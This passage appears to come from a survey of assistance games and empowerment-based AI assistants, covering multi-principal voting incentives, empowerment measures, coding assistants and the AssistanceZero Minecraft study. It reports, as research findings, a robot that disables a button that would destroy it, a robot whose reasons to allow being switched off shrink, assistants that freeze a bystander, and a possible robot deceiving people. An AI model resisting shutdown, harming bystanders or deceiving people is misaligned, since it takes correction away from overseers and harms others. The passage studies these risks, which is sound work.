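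That reply deals too quickly with incomparable options and conflicts between values. If two options really are incomparable, neither choice is a mistake according to the person's own values. An assistant needn't ask about every decision, but a serious conflict between values is worth interrupting the person for, because they may care about making that decision themselves.

Spizzirri's argument is stronger against an assistant whose list of possible goals is fixed. A specification falls into the trap, as Spizzirri defines it, when it stops changing in response to the process it governs. An assistant in an assistance game keeps updating its belief about θ, but it considers only the values its designer included. If "consent" acquires a new meaning that none of those values represents, more evidence won't help the assistant learn it, just as more evidence didn't help the robot whose model of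 drink preferences included only temperature.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, warn that people can look irrational to a robot that assumes every pair of options has a ranking. Someone who has to choose between two incomparable options may choose differently each time.

The person who can't rank a holiday by the sea against one in the mountains will pick each about half the time if a robot keeps making them choose. Under the Boltzmann rule, the robot concludes that the two are equally good. Then the mountain hotel adds a free breakfast, which the robot knows is worth 2 points to this person. With a β of 1, the robot expects them to choose the mountains 88% of the time, but they still choose at random. The robot can account for this by lowering its estimate of how reliable they are. If it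 carries that estimate over to other decisions, it will also have less reason to let them switch it off, just as the fridge robot had less reason to let an owner who made too many mistakes switch it off.

Benavoli and colleagues conclude that assistants need to represent incomplete preferences. Raters of chatbot answers usually have to choose one of two and can't say that the two are incomparable, so the data doesn't show where their preferences are incomplete. Adding an "incomparable" option would be simple, but raters might use it to avoid hard comparisons.

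An assistant that knows some options are incomparable must still choose between them carefully. It might swap the mountain hotel with breakfast for the seaside one, and later swap that for the mountain hotel without breakfast. Neither swap goes against the person's preferences, but together they leave the person with the same mountain hotel and no breakfast. The assistant can avoid this by remembering the options it has given up and never accepting one that is worse than any of them.

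### Several people, one assistant

In variants of the off-switch game, Benavoli and colleagues show that the person has no incentive to lie to the robot. That makes sense when the two share a reward, since misleading the robot would make it less helpful. The incentive changes when the robot also serves someone else.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to any number of people. Each person has a private reward function and tries to maximise only that reward, while the robot tries to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards, so the players no longer have entirely the same goal.

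Suppose three housemates share a robot that makes one large pot of coffee, tea or cocoa. Each housemate asks for a drink, and the robot makes the most requested one, picking at random if there is a tie. The first housemate values coffee at 5.5 points, tea at 4 and cocoa at 0.5. Of the other two, one will ask for tea and the other for cocoa. If the first housemate honestly asks for coffee, the result is a three-way tie, and they get about 3.3 points on average. They can get 4 points by dishonestly asking for tea, because the robot will then make tea.

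Changing the voting rule can't remove the problem in general. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that if a rule makes honesty each voter's best policy whatever the others do, then either it allows only two outcomes or one person decides. A rule that uses chance and still makes honesty the best policy has to be a lottery over rules of roughly these kinds, such as drawing a housemate's name from a hat and letting that person choose. Fickinger and colleagues point out that when a robot learns from several people's demonstrations, the demonstrations are in effect votes. Gibbard's theorem applies when people care little about what they do during a demonstration compared with what the robot will do afterwards.

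In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) give an efficient algorithm for finding the misleading demonstration that best serves the person giving it, when the robot uses a common form of inverse reinforcement learning. So the difficulty of working out the best lie, which sometimes keeps voters honest, offers little protection here. The basic method is to exaggerate. Someone who slightly prefers one side of a room stays entirely on that side, to pull the robot's compromise towards it. Fickinger and colleagues compare this to Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, which users taught to post racist comments in less than a day by feeding it extreme messages.

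Their remedy is to make people experience the consequences of their own demonstrations. Suppose each housemate first has to drink a cup of whatever they ask for. The coffee lover now gets 5.5 + 3.3 = 8.8 points from honesty and 4 + 4 = 8 from lying, so honesty is the better choice. Someone who values coffee at 5, tea at 4.5 and cocoa at 0.5 still does better by lying, which gives them 9 points instead of 8.3. Over all the ways of dividing 10 points among three drinks, the share of people who could ever gain by lying falls from a third to a ninth.

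More demonstrations further reduce the incentive to mislead the robot. If the robot watches for five mornings and counts each person's most frequent request as their vote, the second housemate has to drink tea at least three times to mislead it, which loses 1.5 points and gains only about 1.2. Fickinger and colleagues call an arrangement *collegial* when people earn enough of their reward through their own actions that lying is no longer worthwhile. They suggest that Tay's users would have behaved better if the chatbot had learned from their work accounts.

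The remedy is weakest where an assistant is most useful. In the office-supplies game, the person makes two items and the robot makes 90, so a lie that makes the first two slightly worse can gain the person much more on the rest. In one of Fickinger and colleagues' grid-world tests, a person became honest only when the weight on their own demonstration rose above 100.

The robot may also learn too little from honest demonstrations. Suppose one housemate values coffee at 6, tea at 4 and cocoa at 0, and the other values them at 0, 4 and 6. Tea is best for the pair, with a total of 8 against 6 for either of the others, but neither housemate would ask for it. Fickinger and colleagues propose a robot that grants each person's request only if that person hasn't made it before, and that may stop at any time. People then have a reason to ask for their favourite first, their second choice next, and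 so on, which gives the robot their full rankings. Rankings don't show how strongly people feel, so the robot can still choose badly. With M options, the best possible total is at most a constant times √(M log M) times the total the robot achieves.

Adding up the housemates' points also requires a common scale. The July paper assumes that everyone's points come to the same total, which prevents anyone from gaining influence by claiming to care more. The same assumption gives a housemate with a milk allergy no more points to put toward avoiding the cocoa than one who just finds it too sweet.

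## Helping without inferring a goal: empowerment

A robot that serves several people, or one person who keeps changing their mind, may never find a goal it can safely pursue for them. The robot could still make whatever they decide on easier to get. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of someone facing a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could work out where the person is going and carry the person there, or it could move the objects and let the person walk wherever they like.

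Du and colleagues' robot helps a person without inferring their goal. It tries to increase the person's *empowerment*, a measure of how much their actions can influence what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced this measure in 2005.

### Measuring influence in bits

The empowerment of a person in state s is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where A is what the person does over the next few steps and S′ is the state at the end of them. I is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits that knowing A tells an observer about S′. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose their actions. If every action has a certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about.

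Suppose someone in a corridor has a minute to get into a room. The left-hand door is open and the right-hand door is locked, so they can only end up in the left-hand room, and their empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. If a robot unlocks the right-hand door, they can reach two rooms, and their empowerment rises to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. A third door that leads to one of the same two rooms would add nothing. If the right-hand lock sticks half the time, and they end up in the left-hand room whenever it does, their empowerment is 0.32 bits.

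The formula contains no θ and no prior over goals, so the robot can't be wrong about either. But it still needs a model of how the world responds to the person's actions, and somebody has to decide which outcomes count as different.

### Blocks and spacecraft

Du and colleagues tested the idea in a grid where heavy blocks surround a simulated person who is trying to reach a goal square. The assistant can move the blocks but can't see the goal. It estimates empowerment by simulating 1,000 runs and counting the different places where the person and the blocks end up. For comparison, other assistants inferred the goal from the person's moves:

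| What the assistant assumes about the goal | Person reached it | Average steps, when they did |
|---|---|---|
| It could be any square | 50% | 2.3 |
| It is one of two squares, and one of them is right | 100% | 2.6 |
| It is one of two squares, and both are wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Nothing (the assistant increases empowerment) | 100% | 4.8 |

Inferring the goal clearly worked better than empowerment when the assistant had a short, correct list of possible goals. When the list was long or wrong, the assistant sometimes put a block on the goal itself. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new information, so neither of them moved again. An assistant with a better model of the human would have treated the waiting as a clue, as the pragmatic robot did in ChefWorld.

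Du and colleagues had 20 people play the video game Lunar Lander, in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags, with a copilot that could override their controls. The copilot couldn't see the flags, but its training rewarded it for landing between them. The researchers added a bonus for empowerment, which they estimated roughly from how widely the craft's final position varied over ten random simulations. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it, because the copilot learned to steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. When the bonus was too large, the copilot kept the craft hovering, which prevented the player from landing.

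### Learning to predict a person's influence

Random simulations work poorly in more complicated worlds. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with two learned predictions of later states, one that uses the person's current action and one that leaves it out. An action that doubles the predicted probability of what happens later, for example from 25% to 50%, counts as 1 bit of influence. Neural networks learn these predictions by distinguishing real pairs of earlier and later states from mismatched ones. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to maximize the person's total influence.

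This method measures *effective empowerment*, the influence of the actions the person actually takes. In the corridor, unlocking the right-hand door adds 1 bit if the person then uses each door half the time, and 0.53 bits if they go right 12% of the time. It adds nothing if they never go right, which is sensible because they didn't need the door. But it also adds nothing if they always go right, even though they wanted that door unlocked, because an observer could have predicted their choice.

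Myers and colleagues prove a link between effective empowerment and reward:

√E ≤ (β/e)·J,

where E is now the effective empowerment, added up over time with later steps counting for less, and J is the person's average reward over all the reward functions they might have. The person has to follow the Boltzmann rule with reliability β and be able to reach every state, and the assistant has to look far enough ahead. The possible reward functions also have to be spread evenly, so that the person is as likely to care about one state as about any other.

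More empowerment therefore guarantees more reward on average, but doubling the guaranteed reward requires four times the empowerment. The theorem doesn't show that the most empowering assistant earns the most reward, and it guarantees nothing for a person with one particular goal.

They also tested the method in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The person was a program trained by behaviour cloning. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens:

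| Kitchen | Assistant increases empowerment | Assistant infers the reward | Assistant acts at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 69.3 |

The earlier method from Du and colleagues did worse than random in all three kitchens. The new method did best in each, but the assistant that inferred the reward did no better than random in two kitchens and much worse in the third. The results are therefore weak evidence of how empowerment compares with goal inference done well.

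### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, apply empowerment to an assistant that suggests the next piece of a program. Such assistants often start well, then make a choice the programmer wouldn't have made and has to find and fix. Ellis and colleagues train theirs to write only what is predictable and leave the choices to the programmer.

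They start with finished programs and cut each one off at a random point. A language model then estimates how likely each possible length of the real continuation was. The assistant learns to write the longest continuation, of *i* tokens (short pieces of text), for which

−log₂ p(next *i* tokens | program so far) < η.

If η is 0.32, the continuation as a whole must have a probability above 80%. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 99%, 95%, 90% and 40%. The first three have a combined probability of 85%, and adding the fourth lowers it to 34%, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

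The method relates to empowerment because predictable text carries almost no information about where the program is going, so a person has little influence while typing it. But text can be hard to predict without giving the person much influence. The assistant will stop and wait for a variable name that is hard to predict, even if the name makes no difference to what the program does. The method is also a form of imitation, since the assistant copies the original continuation and uses empowerment only to decide how much of it to copy.

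This training requires no human ratings, and in the experiments the language model Gemma 3 wrote the programs used for it. Gemma also played the programmer in a test on 554 competition problems. It solved 17.6% of them with the help of a small Llama model that had received the empowerment training, compared with 7.0% with the best alternative, an assistant trained always to write the next 20 tokens.

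Eighteen people then tried the trained assistant and an untrained version limited to 20 tokens per suggestion, without knowing which was which. They worked alone on a programming problem for 25 minutes, then spent 15 minutes on the same problem with each assistant.

| | Trained for empowerment | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Would enjoy using it more | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
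| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted, per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

People preferred the assistant that interrupted less, although they accepted fewer of its suggestions (about 17 per person, compared with 21). Ellis and colleagues don't report whether this assistant helped anyone solve the problem. The untrained assistant had no rule for when to stay quiet, so some of the preference may be for short suggestions in general.

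In conversation, influence is harder to measure. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines chatbot replies that take over a user's decisions, for example by giving a verdict when the user asks for a value judgement. A reward model did not score such replies much higher than others, but the paper warns that training on preferences alone may not reliably reduce them. It proposes empowerment as an additional training signal. A weakness of the study is that its grader sometimes labelled similar replies differently for no apparent reason.

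### Influence over the wrong things

Myers and colleagues point out that having a child reduces a family's choices of holiday, and that nobody would want an assistant to discourage people from having children for that reason. Most commitments rule out some options. The hovering spacecraft is another example of this problem, since a craft has nowhere left to go once it has landed.

Even when options are welcome, they may be the wrong ones. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe a robot that can give a person either of two things for three steps:

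- A board of seven switches that do nothing useful. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, so they have 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits.
- Access to any of the four goals the person might have. They can reach one of the four at one of three steps, or none at all, which makes 13 possible histories and log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits.

A robot that maximises empowerment provides the switches, and the person never reaches any goal. The designer could tell the robot to ignore the switches, but knowing that the switches don't matter requires some idea of what people want.

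Maximizing empowerment also doesn't help the robot choose what to make in the office-supplies game. The person's three possible choices always lead to three different piles of supplies, because the pile includes their own two items. Their empowerment is therefore log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, whatever the robot does. It is the same whether the robot makes 90 of the item an expert chose, for a total of 69.0 points, or 90 of the other item, for a total of 24. The robot needs some idea of the goal to choose the right item.

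*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) replaces influence with the ability to reach goals. For every goal the person might have, the robot estimates C, the chance that they would reach it if they tried, with later success counting for less. The person's power is log₂ of the sum of C² over all the goals. Switches that serve no goal add nothing to this sum.

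The measure also accounts for human error. An owner who follows the Boltzmann rule and picks the right one of two drinks 88% of the time is right about 60% of the time with six drinks on the menu, and only 7% with a hundred. Their power is highest with six drinks, whereas their empowerment rises with every drink the robot adds. A robot that increases power may also ask its owner to confirm an order. If one order in ten is a slip and delay matters little, asking once raises C from 0.89 to 0.96, but asking twice wastes more time than it saves.

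Heitzig and Potham calculate that the same robot will usually let people pause it, unless it expects too many pauses or its help is too valuable. They also calculate that it will usually disable a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. Unlike the fridge robot, this robot holds no beliefs about what its owner wants, so it can't learn whether its plan is good from whether its owner presses the button.

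### What happens to everyone else

More influence for one person can mean less for another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small random grids with movable boxes. They trained the assistant either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer and serve the user's goal. Then they counted how often the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random:

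| What the assistant can do | Increases the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some assistants pushed a box towards the bystander's goal and then stood on that goal. Others left a bystander trapped in a corner because letting them out did nothing for the user. Neither objective gave any weight to the bystander, but assistants that inferred the user's goal did more damage once they were powerful. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze the bystander to stop them. The empowerment calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random, so an assistant using it gained less from freezing them.

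The assistant in this test considered only where the user was heading. If a user objects to freezing strangers, that objection is part of θ, so ignoring it isn't a flaw of assistance games as such.

Yang and colleagues also tried having the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They weighted the two equally, though other weights were possible. In 106 grids where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the change increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned significantly less reward.

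Heitzig and Potham choose weights that protect whoever has the least power. In their formula, the power of a group is −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−ξI), where I is each person's power in bits and ξ sets how strongly the formula favours equality. If ξ is 1 and two housemates have 1 bit each, the total is 0. If one of them loses that bit, the total falls below 0 no matter how much power the other gains. The robot doesn't ask the housemates what they want, so they have no opportunity to exaggerate their preferences. This part of the proposal is still theoretical, with no experiments. The robot might also deceive people about each other's behaviour if that helped those people reach their goals.

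### When to infer and when to empower

Inferring the goal should work better than empowerment when the plausible goals are few, the right one is among them, and the person's behaviour reveals which it is. Its advantage is largest when the assistant can do most of the task itself. Empowerment is more promising when nobody can list the goals, when the person hasn't decided yet, or when an obstacle blocks almost anything they might do, but it is a poor guide once the person has committed to a goal.

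The two approaches overlap, because an assistant that is unsure of the goal and expects to learn more has a reason to keep options open. Shah's pie robot, for example, made the crust first because all three pies needed it. Du and colleagues suggest combining the methods, since an assistant that had blocked the person's goal by mistake could have freed them by switching to empowerment.

Heitzig and Potham propose a gradual version, in which the robot weights each goal by its current probability. Suppose a robot can either make tea or set out the ingredients for coffee, tea and cocoa, from which its owner manages to make the right drink 70% of the time. Setting everything out scores 0.7² = 0.49, and making tea scores the probability that the owner wants it. The robot should set everything out when all three drinks are equally likely, and make tea when it is 76% sure the owner wants tea. If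 it also gives old evidence less weight over time, it will go back to offering a choice when the owner's tastes may have changed.

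## Computing an assistant, and the Minecraft comparison with imitation

A robot deciding whether to make tea or set out the ingredients makes a single choice and considers only three possible goals. Most useful work takes many steps towards a goal that nobody could pick from a short list. Earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals, by Laidlaw and colleagues' count, because larger games were too hard to solve. In their own game, a person and an assistant build a house in Minecraft, and the person might want any of about 10⁴⁰⁰ houses. The researchers used this game to compare an assistant with machines that copy people, first in simulation and then with real players.

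### Why planning takes so long

Once a designer has fixed the human model, the best assistant is the solution to a POMDP. The solution has to cover everything the person might do, so the number of possible plans grows rapidly with each step. In the cooking game that Malik and colleagues used, each player has four options at every step. A three-step plan for the robot includes one first action, four second actions (one for each thing the person might have done) and 16 third actions. With four options for each of these 21 decisions, there are 4²¹ plans, or more than four trillion. If a coordinator plans for both players, each decision has 64 options, and there are about 10³⁸ plans.

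The standard exact method, *value iteration*, avoids listing every plan by working backwards from the last step and discarding plans that would not be best under any belief. Its running time still depends heavily on the number of options at each decision. *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 2003) proves that no algorithm can always work out whether a good enough plan exists for a task with no fixed end. Approximate answers are still possible if later rewards count for less, because rewards far enough in the future hardly matter.

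### Using what the person knows

The coordinator has so many options because it considers every rule that links recipes to the person's actions. Malik and colleagues found that it doesn't need to. Value iteration works backwards, so each plan for the robot already specifies how the robot would respond to anything the person might do. Since the person knows the recipe, the solver can work out their best action directly. It can do this for each recipe separately, because once the robot's plan is fixed, the best action for someone who wants soup doesn't depend on what someone who wants a sandwich would do. With ten recipes and four actions, the solver compares 40 values instead of more than a million rules.

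Let V(σ, s, θ) be the total reward from state s onwards if the person wants θ and the robot follows plan σ. Then

V(σ, s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ · maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, aᴿ, s′) · V(σₐ, s′, θ),

where aᴿ is the plan's first action and σₐ is the rest of the plan if the person does *a*. To choose between plans, the robot averages V over its belief about θ. The two players still influence each other, but now only through the choice of σ. A plan that answers tomatoes with more tomatoes, for example, gives someone who wants soup a reason to start with tomatoes.

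Malik and colleagues prove that this shortcut still finds the optimal pair, and that it reduces the time and memory for each step by a factor of |Aᴴ| to the power |Θ|. They measured how long both methods took with two ingredients:

| Possible recipes | Standard value iteration | With the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
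| 6 | ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the standard method hadn't finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. The shortcut also improved approximate solvers. One, which plans only for a sample of beliefs, ran for an hour without finding a useful plan for a game with five ingredients. With the shortcut, it solved games with up to seven.

The change also lets the solver plan for people who make mistakes. A designer can replace the maximum in the formula with an average over the person's actions, weighted by the Boltzmann rule or any other rule that depends on how good each action is. The person in the model still takes the robot's response into account, but doesn't always choose the best action. The shortcut requires that the person see the whole state, so it doesn't apply to games like the one with the CUDA versions, in which the assistant has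 information the person lacks.

In a pilot study, 12 people cooked with two virtual robots. One was designed for a person who would teach it and the other for an expert, and the experimenters told participants which was which. The two did about equally well with two, three or four possible recipes, but with five, the robot designed for teaching succeeded significantly more often. Its advantage over all the recipes together was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Ten of the 12 people preferred it. Malik and colleagues call the study "very preliminary" when they introduce it and "strong evidence" when they discuss it, but "very preliminary" is more accurate. Many participants said they behaved much the same way with both robots, so the benefit may have come from how the robot interpreted their actions rather than from extra teaching.

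Even with the shortcut, the solver calculates a separate value for every possible goal, which is easy for six recipes but impossible for 10⁴⁰⁰ houses.

### How well an efficient method can do

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues worked out how close a polynomial-time method can get to the best pair. They study a game of many short rounds. In each round, the person sees their preference θ, which can change between rounds, and acts. The assistant then sees the action and responds. Unlike in the original definition, the assistant sees the reward after every round.

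They measure success by *assistance regret*, which is α times the total that the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned, minus the total the players actually earned. When α = 1, the players are compared with the best pair itself.

Suppose an owner has six possible cravings at breakfast and can ring a bell once or twice. The robot can bring one of three trays. The first satisfies cravings 1, 2, 4 and 5, the second satisfies 1, 2 and 3, and the third satisfies 4, 5 and 6. The best code uses one ring for the second tray and two for the third, because together they cover every craving. If the robot began by assigning one ring to the first tray, which satisfies the most cravings, it could cover only five of the six.

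The best code for three trays is easy to find. With 200 trays and 20 signals, there are about 10²⁷ sets of trays to choose from, and no known shortcut always works. Computer scientists call this the maximum coverage problem. In 1998, Uriel Feige proved that it is NP-hard even to distinguish cases where some choice covers everything from cases where no choice covers much more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of it.

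Ananthakrishnan and colleagues turn any coverage problem into an assistance game like the one with the trays. An efficient learner with a factor better than 1 − 1/e, and regret per round that shrank reasonably quickly, would therefore give an efficient randomised algorithm for Feige's problem. That would make NP equal to RP, the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient randomised algorithm can solve while never wrongly answering yes and only sometimes wrongly answering no. Few computer scientists believe that the two classes are equal.

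An efficient method can reach 63%, though. It starts by giving each signal a mixture of trays, such as half of one and half of another. A craving counts as fully covered if the shares of suitable trays add up to at least 1 across all the signals. Good mixtures are easy to compute. The method then draws one tray for each signal at random, using the shares as probabilities. Suppose that there are *k* signals and that suitable trays have a share of 1/*k* in each. The mixture counts the craving as fully covered, but after the draw, the chance that at least one signal brings a suitable tray is

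1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ.

That is 75% for two signals and 65% for ten, and it never falls below 1 − 1/e.

The players also have to arrive at the same code without discussing it. To do this, the person computes a good pair of policies from the preferences so far and follows the person's half. For each signal, the assistant keeps a separate record of which responses have worked. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that this works well if the person seldom changes codes and the assistant adapts quickly to each change.

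Regret, measured against 63% of the best total, then grows no faster than T^(3/4) over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. At that rate, reducing regret per round to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. The rate improves to T^(1/2) if the players start with a shared code book, in which each string of signals stands for a complete policy for the assistant, so a person who changes codes can spell out the new one. The same reduction then takes only 100 times as many rounds, and no method can do much better.

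These guarantees would be hard to apply in a real kitchen. The bound for players without a code book grows with the number of actions. For ten signals and ten responses, ignoring constants and logarithms, it falls below a tenth of a point per round only after about 10¹² rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues think that this part of the bound may be too pessimistic. The larger obstacle is that the person also has to follow an algorithm, and engineers can't program a person. They could build the assistant's half, because it uses only the assistant's own actions and the rewards it receives.

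The preferences also have to be fixed before play begins, though they may change from round to round. Suppose there are three drinks and two signals, and each morning someone looks at everything the players have done so far and chooses the preference that suits them worst. Whatever preferences are chosen, some code would have worked on at least two-thirds of the mornings, but the players can't be sure of succeeding on more than half. They fall behind that code by a sixth of a point every morning, however long they learn. Real preferences can react to an assistant, as Bob's did to the conspiracy theories, but people don't choose them to defeat it, so this worst case may be much harsher than what an assistant would face with an owner whose preferences change.

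### Building houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues gave up guarantees and trained a neural network. In their game, the *Minecraft Building Assistance Game*, a person and an assistant share a space of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten types of block, counting air as one. At each step, a player can do nothing, move, place a block or break one. This gives more than 20,000 actions, though most are impossible at any given moment. The goal, which only the person can see, is to build a house from a collection that people had made for an earlier project.

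If d(s, θ) is the smallest number of blocks that the players would have to place or break to turn the present state into the goal, the reward for a step is the reduction in that distance:

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ).

A correct block therefore earns 1 point and a misplaced one loses 1. (The formula printed in the paper has the two distances the other way round, which would reward the players for ruining the house, but the text makes the intention clear.)

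Some kinds of help require little knowledge of the goal. Almost any house needs a foundation, for example, so the assistant can start digging once it has seen the outline. To add decorations, it needs much more specific information.

The obvious way to train an assistant for this game is *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant plays with a simulated person, and PPO makes actions that preceded a high reward more likely. Laidlaw and colleagues found that PPO could easily build a house when given the goal, but the first assistant they trained with it, which wasn't given the goal, contributed nothing.

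They blame noise in the reward. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that a block belongs in a certain place. Placing it earns 0.2 points on average, but loses a point four times out of ten. The reward also includes whatever the person did at the same time, which the assistant hardly controls. PPO has to use this signal to learn both how to guess the house and how to act on the guess. Early in training, nearly every guess is wrong, so the assistant mostly learns that placing and breaking blocks loses points, and it stops doing either.

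The best PPO assistant built 7.2% of the house. To get that far, Laidlaw and colleagues had to reward the assistant only for its own blocks and give it extra encouragement to place the right type. They warn that rewarding it only for its own blocks could be dangerous. Under a shared reward, it doesn't matter who places a block. If only the assistant's blocks count, every block the person places takes away a point the assistant could have earned, so it may do better by keeping the person from building. They didn't report that this happened, but the change removes the shared reward, which is what makes the game an assistance game.

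### AssistanceZero

AssistanceZero learns to predict the goal separately from learning what to do. It adapts AlphaZero, the program that taught itself to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. AlphaZero is given the rules of the game, so it can choose a move by exploring a tree of possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest promising moves and judge the resulting positions. An assistant lacks the information to explore such a tree, because what happens next depends on the person and the reward depends on a goal it can't see.

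AssistanceZero's network therefore makes two extra predictions. It has four outputs, or *heads*, all based on everything that both players have done so far:

| Head | What it predicts | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | which of the assistant's actions are promising | the actions that the search ended up preferring |
| Value | how much reward is still to come | the reward that the players went on to earn |
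| Goal | which type of block belongs at each location | the actual house |
| Human action | what the person will do next | what the simulated person did |

The goal head handles 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses by predicting a probability for each block type at each of the 1,100 locations, rather than a probability for each house. This is enough to estimate the reward for a step because the total reward is the sum of the rewards at each location. If the network predicts an 80% chance that stone belongs at a location and a 20% chance that the location should stay empty, placing stone there earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average.

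Before each action, the program runs a series of imagined games. It begins each one by choosing the assistant's action with the highest value of

Q + c · π · √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average result of that action so far, π is the policy head's estimate of how promising it is, *n* is how often the search has tried the action, and N is the total number of tries for all actions. The second term favours actions that look promising but that the search has rarely tried, and *c* sets how much this matters. The program then draws an action for the person from the network's predictions, works out the new state, and estimates the reward. It continues until it reaches a situation that it hasn't explored, where the value head estimates the rest. After enough imagined games, the program takes one of the actions it has tried most often.

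The network updates its predictions after each imagined action by the person, so the search can account for what the assistant would learn by waiting. In the kitchen example, these updates came from Bayes' rule. Here, the network learns from practice how a person's actions should change its predictions, and nobody has to write down a prior over houses.

Training consisted of about eight million steps of play with a simulated person, the equivalent of some 5,500 full-length games. Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants on 1,000 houses that they had not met in training:

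| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, first version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Turning off the search after training made no difference to these results, so AssistanceZero's advantage doesn't come from extra computation during the test. The policy head had already learned to match the search's output. In a smaller test, a version of the network without memory didn't help at all, which makes sense because most of the evidence about the person's goal is in what they have already done.

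### A simulated person to practise with

An assistant can't practise on real people for millions of steps, so it needs a human model. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight.

Two of them learned to build a given house alone through reinforcement learning. One used PPO with a setting that makes it approximately Boltzmann-rational, and the other used AlphaZero. Three were behaviour clones. Their data came from 18 games by five people, who built alone in half and with an experienced Minecraft player in the other half. One clone learned from the solo games, one from the games with a helper, and one from both.

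The last three models combined copying with planning, using a method called piKL. It searches for actions that earn reward, but a behaviour clone guides which actions it considers, so its choices stay close to what people do.

The table shows the best model of each kind alongside real people. The error measures how badly a model predicted the actions of people building alone.

| Human model | Prediction error | House finished after 5 minutes | After 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
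|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Behaviour clone | 1.89 | 17% | 41% | 71% |
| Clone with planning | 1.98 | 44% | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 42% | 80% | 95% |

The models that only pursued reward built much better than people do and predicted people's actions poorly. The clones predicted people best but built more slowly than people, apparently because small errors accumulated. Adding planning corrected this by letting a clone recover from its errors and continue the house, while its actions still looked roughly human. The resulting model built about as fast as people, partly because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the setting that controls how much it plans to match human speed.

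They also trained an assistant with each model and tested it with all the others. Assistants trained with a planning clone did best overall, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. This counts against Boltzmann rationality, at least as a description of how people build houses. Most results on assistance games rely on Boltzmann rationality, but here an assistant learned more from a model based on only 18 recorded games.

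### The comparison with imitation

For the main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained AssistanceZero with the best planning clone and built two imitators.

The first imitator resembles tools that complete a programmer's code. A behaviour clone played 10,000 games, and a network learned to predict the clone's actions without seeing the goal. As an assistant, this network takes the action it predicts the person will take next, and usually acts only when its confidence in the prediction is high. The second imitator started from the first and then learned from recordings of the experienced player helping people build. This corresponds to *supervised fine-tuning*, in which developers train a chatbot to imitate human-written answers. Laidlaw and colleagues tried 540 combinations of settings to find the best version.

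With the planning clone in the person's place, the results were:

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitates the person | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

AssistanceZero reduced the person's work by about 27%, while the imitators reduced it by 2%. AssistanceZero had an advantage in this test because it had trained with the same model that played the person.

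The test with real people removes that advantage. Sixteen participants each built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitator of a human assistant, with AssistanceZero, and with an expert human player, in varying order and without knowing which assistant was which. They rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5:

| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
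|---|---|---|
| Imitates a human assistant | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
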